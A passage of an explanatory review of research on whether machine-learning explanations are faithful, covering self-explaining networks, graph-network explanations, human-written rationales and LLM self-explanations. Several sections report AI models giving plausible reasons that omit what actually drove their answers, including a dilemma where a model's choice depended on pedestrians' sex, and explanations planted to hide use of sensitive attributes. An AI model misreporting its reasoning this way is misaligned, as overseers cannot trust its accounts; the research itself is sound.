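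On MNIST, accuracy was 99.11 percent with λ at zero, 98.7 percent with λ at 1, the largest value tried, and in between for other values. To measure stability, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched around each input for the point where the relevances changed most relative to the change in the concepts. On the breast cancer and COMPAS data, they found a trade-off between stability and accuracy as λ varied. Yet the penalty often raised accuracy too, probably because it discouraged overfitting. On COMPAS, a SENN with default settings was 82.02 percent accurate, compared with 78.54 percent for a model with fixed weights.

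LIME and other post-hoc methods were much less stable. In one test, slight noise changed a network's confidence in a digit by at most 0.0001, but the post-hoc explanations changed visibly. SENNs were more stable on every dataset in the comparison, as expected of models trained for stability. Their small loss of accuracy is more informative, although the experiments used only small images and tables.

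Even with the penalty, an earlier step that the user can't see sets the relevances, just as one sets the weights in Eisenberg and colleagues' formula. Two very different images with the same concept scores can therefore have different relevances.

### Penalising the wrong reasons

A related penalty lets people tell a model which features to ignore. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, asked annotators' marks to do this job during training, with the loss

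loss = prediction loss + λ × Σ (A × gradient)²

A is 1 for a feature that someone has marked as irrelevant in that example and 0 otherwise. The gradient is of the sum of the model's log probabilities over the classes. The objective also includes an ordinary penalty on large parameters. The researchers did not try to enlarge the gradients of relevant features, because a model that is confident in its answer may rightly have small gradients everywhere.

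A separate network that only imitates annotators can't satisfy this loss, because the gradient comes from the predicting function itself.

Researchers tested this kind of training on images of handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The shade of the square revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network was 99.6 percent accurate on the training images and 55 percent accurate on the test images. After the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to 96 percent, the same as the network reached on digits without squares.

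In another test, they joined measurements of iris flowers to the records of cancer patients, so that the flower's species matched the diagnosis. Removing the flower measurements from the test data lowered accuracy from 92 to 81 percent without the penalty, but barely changed it with the penalty.

These results show that the usual measure of the trade-off, accuracy on held-out training data, can be misleading. That data contains the same misleading squares, so a network that uses them scores higher, and choosing λ by this accuracy would favour no penalty at all. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ until the two parts of the loss are about the same size. A λ ten times too large or too small made little difference, but a much larger one outweighed the prediction loss so heavily that the model's predictions were no better than guesses.

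Marking features takes work, though perhaps not much. When two rules could each classify a set of small coloured images perfectly, the network always learned the same one. Marking that rule's pixels in about 1,000 images, or 5 percent of the data, made the network switch to the other rule. Fifty marked images were enough when every training batch included some of them.

The researchers also tried a version without human marks, in which they trained a model, penalised the features with the largest gradients and trained again. One repeat restored normal accuracy on the digits with grey squares, but after several repeats some models went back to using the squares. The procedure can reveal different reasons for equally accurate predictions, but a person still has to choose among them.

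Gradients describe only tiny changes, so a model could rely on a feature and still have a gradient of zero for it. A staircase-shaped function, for example, is flat almost everywhere but still rises. The tests with random squares and missing flower measurements changed the features outright, and their results suggest that the models did not have this problem. In the clothing experiment by Dembinsky and colleagues, however, training appeared to change the explanations more than the network's behaviour.

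### Explaining with a few training examples

Instead of weighting features, a model can point to similar cases. Iwata and Yoshikawa (2021), in *Training Deep Models to Be Explained with Fewer Examples*, pair an ordinary prediction model with an explanation model that makes its own prediction from training examples. For each class, the explanation model computes

score = Σ (influence of a training example × its similarity to the new case)

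A positive influence makes the class more likely for similar cases, and a negative one makes it less likely. An influence of zero drops the example from the explanation. Both models use the same network to turn inputs into features, so training can reshape those features to suit them both:

loss = prediction loss + λ × disagreement between the models + η × number of influences in use

The researchers defined faithfulness as the share of test cases where the two models chose the same class. They compared three approaches on four small datasets, the largest with 2,310 examples:

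| Approach | Accuracy | Faithfulness with few examples |
|---|---|---|
| Train the prediction model, then fit the explanation model to it | High | Low |
| Predict from the examples alone | Low | Perfect by definition |
| Train both models together | Close to the first approach | High |

A trained network is hard to imitate with a few examples, and a model that predicts only from those examples is too inflexible. Joint training works better because the prediction model can learn a solution that a few examples describe well. On a set of 1,000 photographs, the jointly trained model chose a representative image for each of the ten classes. Without the penalty on the number of examples, it chose several images from some classes and none from others.

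The trade-off remained under joint training. With ten examples per explanation, raising λ generally increased faithfulness and reduced accuracy. Joint training also took about 1.2 to 1.8 times as long as fitting an explanation model to a finished network, not counting the time to train that network.

Agreement on the class is also a weak standard of faithfulness, since two models can reach the same answer by weighing the evidence differently. Its practical advantage is that users can compare the two answers on a new case without knowing the correct one, and set the explanation aside when the answers differ.

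### The shortest explanation of a graph

Short explanations are easier to read, and most of these designs reward brevity in some way. Research on graph neural networks shows the possible effects of that reward most clearly. These networks process data made of nodes joined by edges, such as atoms joined by chemical bonds, and repeatedly update each node's numbers using those of its neighbours.

A self-explainable graph network applies the selector-and-predictor design to graphs. An extractor scores each edge, and a classifier predicts the label from the subgraph of high-scoring edges. The loss usually penalizes the size of that subgraph.

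*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) works out which explanations this objective favours. It assumes that the extractor keeps or drops each edge completely, that the model always predicts correctly, and that its classifier gives every graph its true label. The prediction loss is then at its minimum, so only the size penalty can still fall. The total loss is lowest exactly when each explanation is one of the smallest subgraphs that still receive the same label as the full graph.

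The faithfulness score is the harmonic mean of sufficiency and necessity, so it is zero if either is zero. An explanation is sufficient if the prediction stays the same when the rest of the graph changes, and necessary if the prediction changes when the explanation changes.

Suppose the task is to decide whether a graph contains any edges, and the graph is a triangle:

1. A single edge is enough for the answer "yes", so the smallest explanation with an edge shows just one of the three.
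2. Changing the other two edges can't alter the answer, so the explanation is fully sufficient.
3. Removing the edge on display leaves two others, so the answer is still "yes" and the necessity score is zero.
4. The faithfulness score is therefore zero as well.

An explanation can score zero and still be good. Pointing to an edge is a good reason for saying that the graph has one, but it scores zero because the evidence is redundant. An explanation of a film review with three damning words would also score zero if it showed only one of them.

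A more troubling result in the paper concerns a second model, which decides whether every node has an edge. When it answers "yes", any single edge is again a smallest explanation, because both of its nodes have an edge. The two models would therefore give the same explanations for every graph they both label "yes", even though their rules differ. A user couldn't tell from these explanations that adding one isolated node would change the second model's answer but not the first's. When the second model answers "no", any single node is a smallest explanation, even one that has an edge in the full graph.

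Longer explanations can fix this but may be too long to use. One stricter standard requires the prediction to stay the same whichever parts of the original graph are added back. An explanation that meets this standard for the rule about every node needs enough edges to touch all the nodes, so it grows with the graph. For the rule about any edge, the explanation with the best faithfulness score is the entire graph.

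Azzolin and colleagues also identify tasks where brevity doesn't cause this harm. If a positive label depends only on whether some pattern is present, such as a particular ring of atoms, a smallest explanation also meets the stricter standard. For other tasks, they add a simple linear rule that uses the nodes' features directly. In one test, a graph was positive if it had a cycle and at least two red nodes. The rule learned to count the red nodes, so the subgraph only had to show the cycle. One design's accuracy rose from 95 to 100 percent.

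On real data, ordinary self-explainable graph networks lost little accuracy. Three designs scored two or three points below a standard graph network on three of five datasets and about the same or slightly better on the other two. Results varied by one to three points between runs, so some of these gaps may be due to chance.

### Explanations that change on a second pass

If a subgraph contains everything that mattered, running the model again on that subgraph should produce the same explanation. *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* (Tai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found that the explanation often changes. On datasets where the important edges are known, those edges mostly kept their scores, while the scores of unimportant ones changed.

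The remedy is to train the model as usual, freeze the network that encodes the graph, and then fine-tune the rest with a loss on the difference between the two explanations. In an example with five separately trained models, the explanations became more alike and closer to the known answers.

Tai and colleagues present this as a way to train for faithfulness directly. Since the classifier reads only the explanation, identical explanations guarantee the same prediction. But different explanations can also lead to the same prediction, because different subgraphs can have the same label. An extractor can also easily achieve consistency in a useless way, by keeping every edge.

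*Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (Tai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the changes to the way graph networks share information. On the second pass, low-scoring edges carry less information, so the remaining nodes receive different messages from their neighbours. The researchers suggest that some scores are stable because they come from the nodes the edges join, while others depend mostly on the edges' surroundings.

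They tested this idea by varying the weight of the brevity penalty on artificial graphs whose label depends on which of two shapes is attached. Accuracy stayed at about 95 to 97 percent with light penalties, then fell to 93 percent at a weight of 0.5 and 81 percent at a weight of 1. As the penalty grew, the explanation could no longer hold all the evidence the model needed, and the scores of important edges also began to change with their surroundings.

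Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found in *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* that a penalty that is too light leaves room for irrelevant edges, and that the explanations then include different ones when models are trained from different random starting points. The penalty therefore has to be heavy enough to remove most irrelevant edges but light enough to preserve accuracy.

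The 2026 work on surroundings also proposes a way to clean up explanations after training:

new score = max(0, (1 − η × change between passes) × old score)

With η at 1, an edge that falls from 0.8 to 0.3 on the second pass gets a new score of 0.4, while an edge that stays at 0.7 keeps its score and now ranks above it. Rescoring edges this way brought explanations closer to the known answers and added only about 4 to 6 percent to the computing time.

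However, an explanation can match the known answers without being faithful to the model's prediction. An unstable edge with a score of 0.8 influenced the original prediction, so lowering its score can make the explanation less faithful. The model could predict again from the cleaned graph, but its prediction might change.

Feeding a model its own explanations several times can also improve accuracy. *Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection* (2026) uses this method to filter out misleading edges in graphs. Accuracy improved most when the training data contained strong misleading correlations.

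### Accurate graph models with unrelated explanations

The theorem about smallest explanations assumes that the classifier labels every subgraph correctly, which training does not guarantee. A graph extractor can also signal the label to its classifier, as other selectors can. *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) shows that many of these networks can reach the best possible loss with explanations unrelated to how they infer the label, and that most faithfulness measures can miss them. Such explanations sometimes arise in normal training, and an attacker can also plant them to hide a model's use of sensitive attributes.

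*How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues, 2023) had already raised doubts by comparing models' explanations with random subgraphs of the same size. One model classified every graph correctly on a task where the label depends on a shape attached to the graph. Removing its explanation changed whether it was right in only 1 percent of cases, while removing a random subgraph did so in 50 percent.

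That model compares parts of a graph with typical examples it has learned. Christiansen and colleagues suggest that its explanations may be faithful to those comparisons but lose accuracy when translated into nodes and edges. The test also shares a weakness with other deletion tests: a partial graph may be unlike anything the model saw in training.

### Training a model so that faithfulness can be measured

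One way around this problem is to routinely include incomplete inputs in training. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) does this with RoBERTa, a text model that first learns language by filling in hidden words. That early training usually hides about 15 percent of the words, and the model can lose its ability to handle the gaps when it is later trained on a specific task.

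Their method leaves half of each training batch unchanged. For each text in the other half, it hides a random share of the words, from 0 to 100 percent. REAL-X trains its predictor with similar random hiding, but here the model still reads the whole text when it makes an ordinary prediction.

With the mixed method, accuracy on complete texts did not fall on any of the 16 datasets and rose on some. Hiding words in every training text reduced accuracy and often made training unstable. The mixed method needed roughly twice as many passes through the data, though, and on two artificial question-answering tasks, the larger version of RoBERTa failed to train properly in up to three of five runs.

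The researchers then checked whether the model treated incomplete texts as normal. When every word is hidden, a model should do about as well as always guessing the most common label. Models with standard training did worse, while those with the new training matched it. A statistical test on the models' internal values also flagged incomplete texts as unusual much less often after the new training. Such a test can detect unfamiliar inputs but can't prove that there are none.

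This makes faithfulness simple to measure. The test hides the words ranked highest in an explanation, recalculates the ranking, and repeats until every word is hidden. If accuracy falls faster than it does with random hiding, the highly ranked words matter. A score of zero means the ranking is no better than random, and 100 percent means that accuracy drops immediately to its level with every word hidden.

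| Explanation method | Sentiment of film reviews | Questions needing two facts |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 40.4% | 96.3% |
| Gradient times input, with sign | −12.2% | 65.7% |
| Leave-one-out, without sign | 54.9% | 96.3% |
| Leave-one-out, with sign | 171.3% | 136.0% |
| Search for the most damaging order | 187.3% | 139.2% |

Scores can exceed 100 percent when a method separates words that support the prediction from words that oppose it. Hiding only the supporting words can push the model towards the wrong label, which is worse than hiding every word.

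The last method in the table searches for the order of hiding words that does the most damage. It scores highly partly because it optimises the explanation for the same test used to evaluate it. The scores are still informative if one accepts the test's definition of importance, but they don't measure how the model combines the words. Madsen and colleagues also could not show directly that their training made explanations more faithful, because the test isn't valid for a model that hasn't been trained on incomplete texts.

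The method probably keeps its accuracy because it doesn't restrict what the model can use for a prediction. SENNs, by contrast, constrain how the prediction responds to the input, and graph extractors limit what the classifier receives. With this method, RoBERTa only has to learn an additional skill, and Madsen and colleagues argue that large language models have spare capacity. Madsen and colleagues mostly leave models that write text one word at a time to future work, but they cite an earlier study that trained GPT-2 to handle partial inputs in a similar way.

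## Do reasons written in words report what decided the answer?

Researchers can test an explanation that ranks the words of the input by hiding some of those words. This works less well when the explanation is a written sentence, because the sentence may contain something that isn't in the input. If a model's reason is "Snowboarding is done outside", for example, the input may contain no such statement to hide. Researchers have had to find other ways to check whether written reasons match how a model reached its answer.

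### Learning to explain from people

Many models have learned to write reasons by imitating people. To build the e-SNLI dataset, Camburu and colleagues had 6,325 online workers explain the labels of about 570,000 sentence pairs. Each pair was labeled "entailment" (the second sentence follows from the first), "contradiction" or "neutral". The workers saw the correct label, highlighted the words that mattered, and then wrote an explanation that used at least half of those words.

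The instructions asked for explanations that made sense on their own, such as "Anyone can knit, not just women." Of the explanations collected, 11 percent mostly copied the two sentences into a stock phrase, and the researchers replaced these. In a sample of 1,000, they judged about 10 percent of the explanations wrong. The rate was 20 percent for entailment, where workers often gave only part of the reason.

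### Answering first or explaining first

The version that answers first uses a classifier to pick the label and a second component to write an explanation that begins with that label. During training, this second component always received the correct label, so it learned to justify whatever label it was given. In the version that explains first, one network writes an explanation from the two sentences, and a separately trained network predicts the label from the explanation alone.

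A model that answered before explaining predicted labels almost as accurately as one that gave no explanations. Explaining first lowered label accuracy by about two points but raised the share of correct explanations from 35 percent to between 50 and 64 percent.

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, distinguish two kinds of faithfulness that can be confused in this comparison. An explanation is causally faithful if the prediction depends on it, which requires the explanation to come first. It has explanatory faithfulness if it describes how the model decided, which an explanation written after the prediction can also do.

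Explaining first guarantees only that the text influences the label. In this dataset, the word "sleeping" in the second sentence often signals a contradiction, and the explanations follow patterns that reveal the label. Workers often wrote "One cannot X and Y simultaneously" for contradictions and "X implies Y" for entailment. A model could therefore work like this:

1. It reads "A man is eating" and "A man is sleeping".
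2. The explaining network treats "sleeping" as a sign of contradiction and ignores the first sentence when choosing what kind of explanation to write.
3. It fills in the usual pattern: "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously."
4. The label network recognises the pattern and predicts "contradiction".

The explanation is true and it determined the label, but it omits the shortcut that the first network used to reach the answer. Its phrasing can encode an answer that the first network has already worked out, just as a selector's choice of words can.

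Camburu and colleagues found that shortcuts help models much less with writing explanations than with choosing labels. Networks that saw only the second sentence got 66 of 100 labels right but only about 7 of 100 explanations. A correct explanation is therefore some evidence that the model used both sentences, though not that it used them in the way it describes.

### The cost of relying on the explanation

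Explaining first lowers accuracy more on other tasks. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, trained versions of T5, a general-purpose language model, on e-SNLI and on CoS-E, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life with explanations written by people. The first row of the table follows from the paper's other figures.

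| What the model predicts from | e-SNLI | CoS-E, three choices | CoS-E, five choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| The input alone | 91.0% | 69.2% | 61.8% |
| A generated explanation alone | 89.1% | 53.5% | 45.5% |
| A human explanation alone | 97.7% | 84.8% | 68.6% |
| The input and a human explanation | 98.7% | 90.4% | 80.8% |

Predicting from a generated explanation alone lowered accuracy by about two points on e-SNLI but about 16 on CoS-E. Most of the CoS-E loss came from poor explanations, since human explanations alone gave better accuracy than the questions did. But people knew the answer when they wrote their explanations, and the explaining network was not told which answer to support.

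A good explanation can leave out information needed to answer the question. One question asks what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, and the choices are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The human explanation is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." A network given only this explanation and the choices has to answer without the question. Adding the question to human explanations raised accuracy by 6 points with three choices and 12 with five.

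### What annotators cannot know

Annotators don't know how a network reaches its answers. Madsen and colleagues therefore argue that training a model to imitate annotators' explanations teaches it to be convincing, whether or not its own explanations are faithful.

Suppose a network labels a pair of sentences "contradiction" only because the second contains the word "sleeping". A faithful explanation would be "The second sentence contains the word 'sleeping'." But the human explanation is "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously", so the explanation loss trains the network to give that explanation instead of the faithful one.

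Scoring explanations by their similarity to human ones has the same fault. BLEU, a common score, counts the phrases that two texts share. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* that if the correct label is A and the model predicts B, an explanation that supports A will score higher than one that supports B, although it cannot be the model's reason for choosing B.

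Although imitating human explanations doesn't reward faithfulness, the resulting explanations may still be faithful. Madsen and colleagues note that when one network produces both the answer and the explanation, the explanation can in principle draw on everything that led to the answer. If the network also solves the task much as people do, a human-sounding explanation may be accurate.

One of the e-SNLI experiments suggests that a model's explanation can fail to report what decided its answer. Camburu and colleagues took the model that answers before explaining and, without further training, gave it sentence pairs from many kinds of writing and speech. It labelled 57 percent correctly, well above the third or so expected from guessing. But in a sample of 100, only 2 percent of the explanations that accompanied correct labels were correct. Most were nonsense or off topic, so they did not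 describe what the model was using to label the new sentences.

### Searching for contradictions

If a model explains one answer with "Snowboarding is done outside" and another with "Snowboarding is not done outside", something has gone wrong. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, searched for such pairs automatically:

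1. They trained a network to work backwards from a first sentence and an explanation to a second sentence.
2. They took an explanation the original model had written and made contradictory versions, by deleting "not" or changing the pattern. For example, "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" became "Eat implies sleep."
3. The backwards network proposed a second sentence that might lead the original model to write the contradictory version.
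4. They gave the original model this sentence and checked whether it wrote exactly those words.

The snowboarding explanations came from this search. Given a man snowboarding in midair, the model labelled "A guy is outside in the snow" as entailment and "The guy is outside" as a contradiction. Starting from 9,824 test pairs, the search found 540 distinct contradictions. The researchers checked 100 of them and judged that 82 used realistic sentences, which suggests that about 443 of the 540 were realistic, a success rate of 4.5 percent.

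The search probably missed some contradictions, because it counted only exact matches. But the researchers tried three times to find them by hand and found none, so contradictions may be uncommon in ordinary use.

Contradictory explanations can both be faithful. A model might detect a dog in a picture when asked whether there is an animal, then miss it when asked whether there is a husky. It could explain the first answer with "there is a dog" and the second with "there is no dog", and accurately report the basis for each. The snowboarding model predicted its labels from its explanations alone, so its false statement about snowboarding led to the wrong label, which is better evidence of bad reasoning than of a false report.

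### Do the answer and the explanation respond together?

T5 researchers warned that a model answering and explaining in one output might "just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation". Wiegreffe and colleagues quoted this warning and devised two tests that a faithful explanation should pass.

The noise test adds random noise to the numbers that represent the input words. If the explanation depends on the same computation as the answer, both should break down at about the same level of noise. On the hamburger question, the model kept answering "have fun" with a sensible reason up to a noise variance of 15. At 20, both the answer and the explanation turned into fragments. Across the three-choice questions, accuracy fell most between those two levels, and the explanations were least useful at 20. The other datasets gave similar results.

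The input test checks whether the same words matter to both the label and the explanation. The researchers used gradients to find the words that most affected the label, hid the top 10, 20 or 30 percent, and retrained the model. This worsened the explanations more than hiding random words did. Hiding the words that most affected the explanation also reduced label accuracy more than random hiding did.

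Wiegreffe and colleagues acknowledge that passing these tests is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. The two unconnected networks imagined earlier, one answering and the other imitating annotators, could also pass, because both would need words such as "hamburger" and "friends" and both would fail once noise obscured those words.

### Explanations that give the answer away

Another approach is to test whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's output, a property called simulatability. But an explanation like "The answer is B" helps the observer a great deal without giving any reason. Hase and colleagues estimated that human explanations alone reveal the label about 97 percent of the time in e-SNLI and 85 percent in CoS-E. They don't consider this a fault, since a good reason often implies its conclusion, but they wanted to measure what else the explanation contributes.

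They trained another T5 model as the observer and split the cases by whether it could predict the output from the explanation alone. If it could, the explanation counts as leaking. The leakage-adjusted simulatability score, or LAS, gives both groups equal weight:

gain = accuracy from input and explanation − accuracy from input alone

LAS = ½ × (gain in leaking cases + gain in other cases)

Suppose two models each make 100 predictions:

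| Model and cases | Number of cases | Correct from input alone | Correct with explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, leaking | 90 | 63 | 90 | +30 points |
| A, other | 10 | 7 | 5 | −20 points |
| B, leaking | 50 | 35 | 45 | +20 points |
| B, other | 50 | 35 | 45 | +20 points |

Model A's explanations raise the observer's overall accuracy from 70 to 95 percent, while model B's raise it only to 90. But A's LAS is 5 and B's is 20, because A's explanations mislead the observer whenever they don't reveal the answer.

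Hase and colleagues compared human explanations with those of four T5 designs. Two learn to predict and explain jointly. In the other two, a network predicts the label from the input and a generated explanation.

| Source of the explanation | LAS, e-SNLI | LAS, CoS-E |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.3 | 14.7 |
| Side by side, written without the predicted label | −15.8 | −7.1 |
| Side by side, written to fit the predicted label | 4.3 | −1.3 |
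| Read by the label network, one per input | 0.6 | 3.8 |
| Read by the label network, one per possible label | 6.7 | 10.3 |

Explanations written to fit a particular label scored higher on both datasets. This is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a model that already has the answer can generate a reason to fit it. The adjustment also reduces the reward for leakage without removing it. In the example, model A still gains 30 points in the leaking cases, perhaps only because its explanations name the answer. Most e-SNLI explanations leak, so the few that don't determine half the score. The two designs that matched or beat people on e-SNLI each had a margin of error of more than four points.

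Online workers also rated the explanations out of five. Their ratings did not correlate well with LAS. The best predictor of the ratings was whether the observer could get the answer from the explanation alone, so people seem to have preferred explanations that gave the answer away.

None of the four designs differed significantly in accuracy from a T5 model that didn't generate explanations. The largest drop was 2.1 points, on CoS-E, compared with 16 points in Wiegreffe and colleagues' experiment. This is probably because these models could still use the input when predicting. Access to the input protects accuracy, but it also lets the model predict without using its explanation.

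Explanations can also improve accuracy without being faithful. *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?* (2025) reports that explanations from language models raised e-SNLI accuracy by 8 to 19 points compared with no explanation. Accuracy was another 10 to 21 points higher with human explanations, perhaps because annotators had seen the correct labels and usually revealed them in their explanations.

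*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) put human explanations of e-SNLI examples into language models' prompts. In one set of tests, choosing the explanations at random gave 72.6 percent accuracy. Choosing them by one measure of faithfulness gave 76.2 percent with the highest-scoring explanations and 75.6 percent with the lowest. Choosing them by a second measure gave 74.1 percent with the highest-scoring and 76.3 percent with the lowest.

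### Explaining answers about pictures

When a question comes with a picture, researchers can also compare how much the answer and the explanation depend on the question and on the picture. Ambsdorf (2022), in *Benchmarking Faithfulness*, studied a model that answers first. Its explaining network receives internal features from the answering network, along with the question and the predicted answer. The explaining network could therefore ignore the features and make up a plausible reason from the question and answer alone.

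Ambsdorf removed these extra inputs step by step and measured whether the answer and the explanation depended on the same parts of the input. On a version of e-SNLI that replaces the first sentence with a picture, the match improved for the words but not for the picture. On a set of questions about photographs, it improved for neither. Forcing the explanation to use the answering network's features therefore did not reliably make the explanation depend on the same evidence as the answer.

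Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, tested newer models both when they answered before explaining and when they explained first. Text mattered more than pictures throughout, but pictures contributed more to explanations than to answers, and this gap was larger when the model explained first. A model might answer "yellow" to a question about a banana mostly from the wording, then explain its answer by describing the banana in the picture.

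If the explanation comes first, information from the picture can reach the answer through the explanation's words, which would count as text. The wider gap therefore doesn't show that explaining first is less faithful.

### Do the early results hold for current language models?

Most of the early experiments used small models trained for one or two tasks. Siegel and colleagues tested 75 language models, with up to 72 billion parameters, on e-SNLI and two sets of common-sense questions. They inserted a random adjective or adverb into the input and checked whether the word changed the prediction and whether the new explanation mentioned it.

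In one example, the model was told that a man was sweeping the ground while someone else entered a building. It was almost certain that this didn't settle whether the man was outdoors. When the building was described as "greyish", the model switched to 94 percent confidence that he was outdoors. It explained that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, and did not mention the word that had changed its answer.

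An earlier version of this test checked only whether explanations mentioned inserted words that changed the prediction, so a model could get a perfect score by repeating the whole input. Siegel and colleagues also counted mentions of inserted words that made no difference. By this stricter standard, larger models gave more faithful explanations than smaller ones from the same family. The test still misses mentions that use a synonym for the inserted word. It can also miss an important word when the input already contains another reason for the same answer, because inserting the word then changes little.

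They also compared models that imitated human explanations in the prompt with versions trained to follow instructions. The imitating models scored higher for faithfulness on e-SNLI and the instruction-trained models scored higher on one of the other datasets, partly because the human examples differed in length. Imitation therefore did not consistently make explanations less faithful, although the argument about annotators might suggest that it would.

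One possible reason, according to Siegel and colleagues, is that when a problem has one natural solution method and the model is good at it, the explanation people find most plausible may also be the true one. Imitating human explanations then works by coincidence, and it would fail when a model uses a method that people would not expect or approve of.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether explanations help an observer predict what a model will do in a different case. This avoids much of the leakage problem, because naming the first answer doesn't reveal the second. For instance, a model diagnoses a patient and explains why, and an observer then predicts its diagnosis of a patient who differs in one or two respects. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

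score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

An explanation that raises the observer's accuracy from 70 to 80 percent provides a third of the possible improvement. On this measure, explanations from 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, scored between 11 and 37 percent across 7,000 pairs of cases. Scores rose with model size in one family of open models but showed no clear trend among the proprietary ones. Scores averaged over the models ranged from 6 percent on moral dilemmas to 43 percent on diabetes.

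Much of this benefit does not depend on a model's self-knowledge. The researchers replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The scores fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, so the substitutes kept roughly 90 percent of the benefit. An explanation can evidently help an observer by giving the reasons most models would have for that answer.

The remaining difference still matters because it appeared in all five model families, even when the substitute came from a stronger model. Some of it could come from the private reasoning that many of these models write before answering. But one family did no such reasoning and still explained itself slightly better than other models explained it, which suggests its explanations contained some information about its own decisions.

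About 6 to 15 percent of explanations, depending on the model, led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

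## Can a language model be trained to explain itself faithfully?

A faithful explanation of GPT-5.2's choice in the driving dilemma would have mentioned that the sex of the pedestrians mattered. To train a model to give such explanations, developers need a way to score them. They usually can't read a language model's reasons from its internal numbers, but they can change the prompt and see what the model does.

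### Changing one thing in the prompt

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, illustrate the test with an imagined example:

1. A model reads that Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report. Asked why, it chooses "to be helpful" over "to take credit" and explains that staying late is generous.
2. The researchers insert one word, so that Jordan "secretly" stayed late.
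3. The model now chooses "to take credit". The two prompts differ only in that word, so the word must have changed the answer.
4. The researchers check the new explanation. A faithful one would mention that secrecy suggests a selfish motive. If the explanation still describes a generous colleague, it leaves out what changed the answer.

The test only checks whether the explanation accounts for a change whose cause the researchers already know, so it doesn't show why the model first chose "to be helpful".

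In another common version of the test, researchers plant a hint, such as a user's opinion about the right answer, and check whether the model reports using it. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) applied this kind of test to models that write out their reasoning before answering. Mayne and colleagues object that newer models follow such hints less and less often, leaving fewer cases to examine.

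Like Siegel and colleagues, Cheah and colleagues count mentions of inserted text even when it didn't change the answer. Their score is the correlation between whether the text changed the answer and whether the explanation mentions it. Suppose the text changes the answer in 100 cases and makes no difference in another 100. If the explanations mention it in 80 of the first 100 and 20 of the second, the correlation is 0.6. A model that always mentions the text, or never does, gets no credit.

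### Teaching a model to name the word that mattered

One way to train a model to explain itself faithfully is to find the word that most influenced its answer and teach it to give that word as its explanation. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) did this in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, using the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Tulu-2, a model built on Llama 2. The models classified tweets by sentiment and news headlines by topic, and determined whether one sentence follows from another.

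For each text, the researchers used a leave-one-out measure of influence, based on how far the probability of the original answer fell when they hid each word. In "I hate waking up early", the most influential word might be "hate". They turned it into three styles of explanation:

- An attribution names the word "hate".
- A redaction repeats the sentence with "hate" blacked out.
- A counterfactual replaces the word to reverse the answer, as in "I love waking up early."

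Each training run used 50,000 explanations in one style, based on the model's own answers. The researchers added 10,000 examples from the model's earlier training to preserve its other skills.

The researchers tested each explanation by editing the text as the explanation indicated and asking the model again in a new conversation. They counted the explanation as faithful if the answer changed. The table shows the share of faithful explanations before and after training.

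| Model and style | Tweets | Sentence pairs | Headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, attribution | 12.0% → 30.0% | 19.9% → 45.7% | 24.8% → 19.9% |
| 7B, redaction | 10.2% → 27.1% | 24.4% → 35.5% | 23.7% → 32.3% |
| 7B, counterfactual | 17.3% → 24.1% | 7.6% → 17.0% | 8.7% → 24.9% |
| 13B, attribution | 14.0% → 25.5% | 17.7% → 29.9% | 18.5% → 28.1% |
| 13B, redaction | 11.0% → 20.4% | 31.7% → 30.6% | 14.9% → 26.5% |
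| 13B, counterfactual | 30.3% → 59.5% | 24.3% → 19.2% | 4.9% → 41.7% |

The share rose in 15 of the 18 comparisons. When the models were trained on correct labels instead, it fell in 12 of the 18 and never rose by as much as four points, so the gains did not come simply from more practice on the tasks.

The attribution and redaction scores are low partly because hiding one word often isn't enough to change an answer. In a sample of 1,000 tweets, hiding the most influential word changed the 7B model's answer only 34.2 percent of the time. No other single word could have done better, because there are only two labels and the most influential word is the one that most lowers the original answer's probability. The trained model's 30.0 percent is therefore close to the highest score possible, assuming training didn't change that maximum much.

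Some of the comparisons are less reliable because Doi and colleagues excluded explanations that broke the instructions, for example by changing two words instead of one. From about 5,000 tweets, the 7B model produced only 529 usable counterfactuals before training and 4,215 afterwards, so the two scores are based on quite different sets of tweets. The attribution results are more reliable because each includes more than 4,200 explanations both before and after training.

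### Do the gains transfer?

Doi and colleagues tested the 13B model on explanation styles it had not practised, to check whether it had learned only a narrow habit of naming influential words. After attribution training on tweets, the model also scored higher on redactions and counterfactuals, even though a counterfactual requires a new sentence that contradicts the original answer. The researchers suggest that training may improve a general ability to explain.

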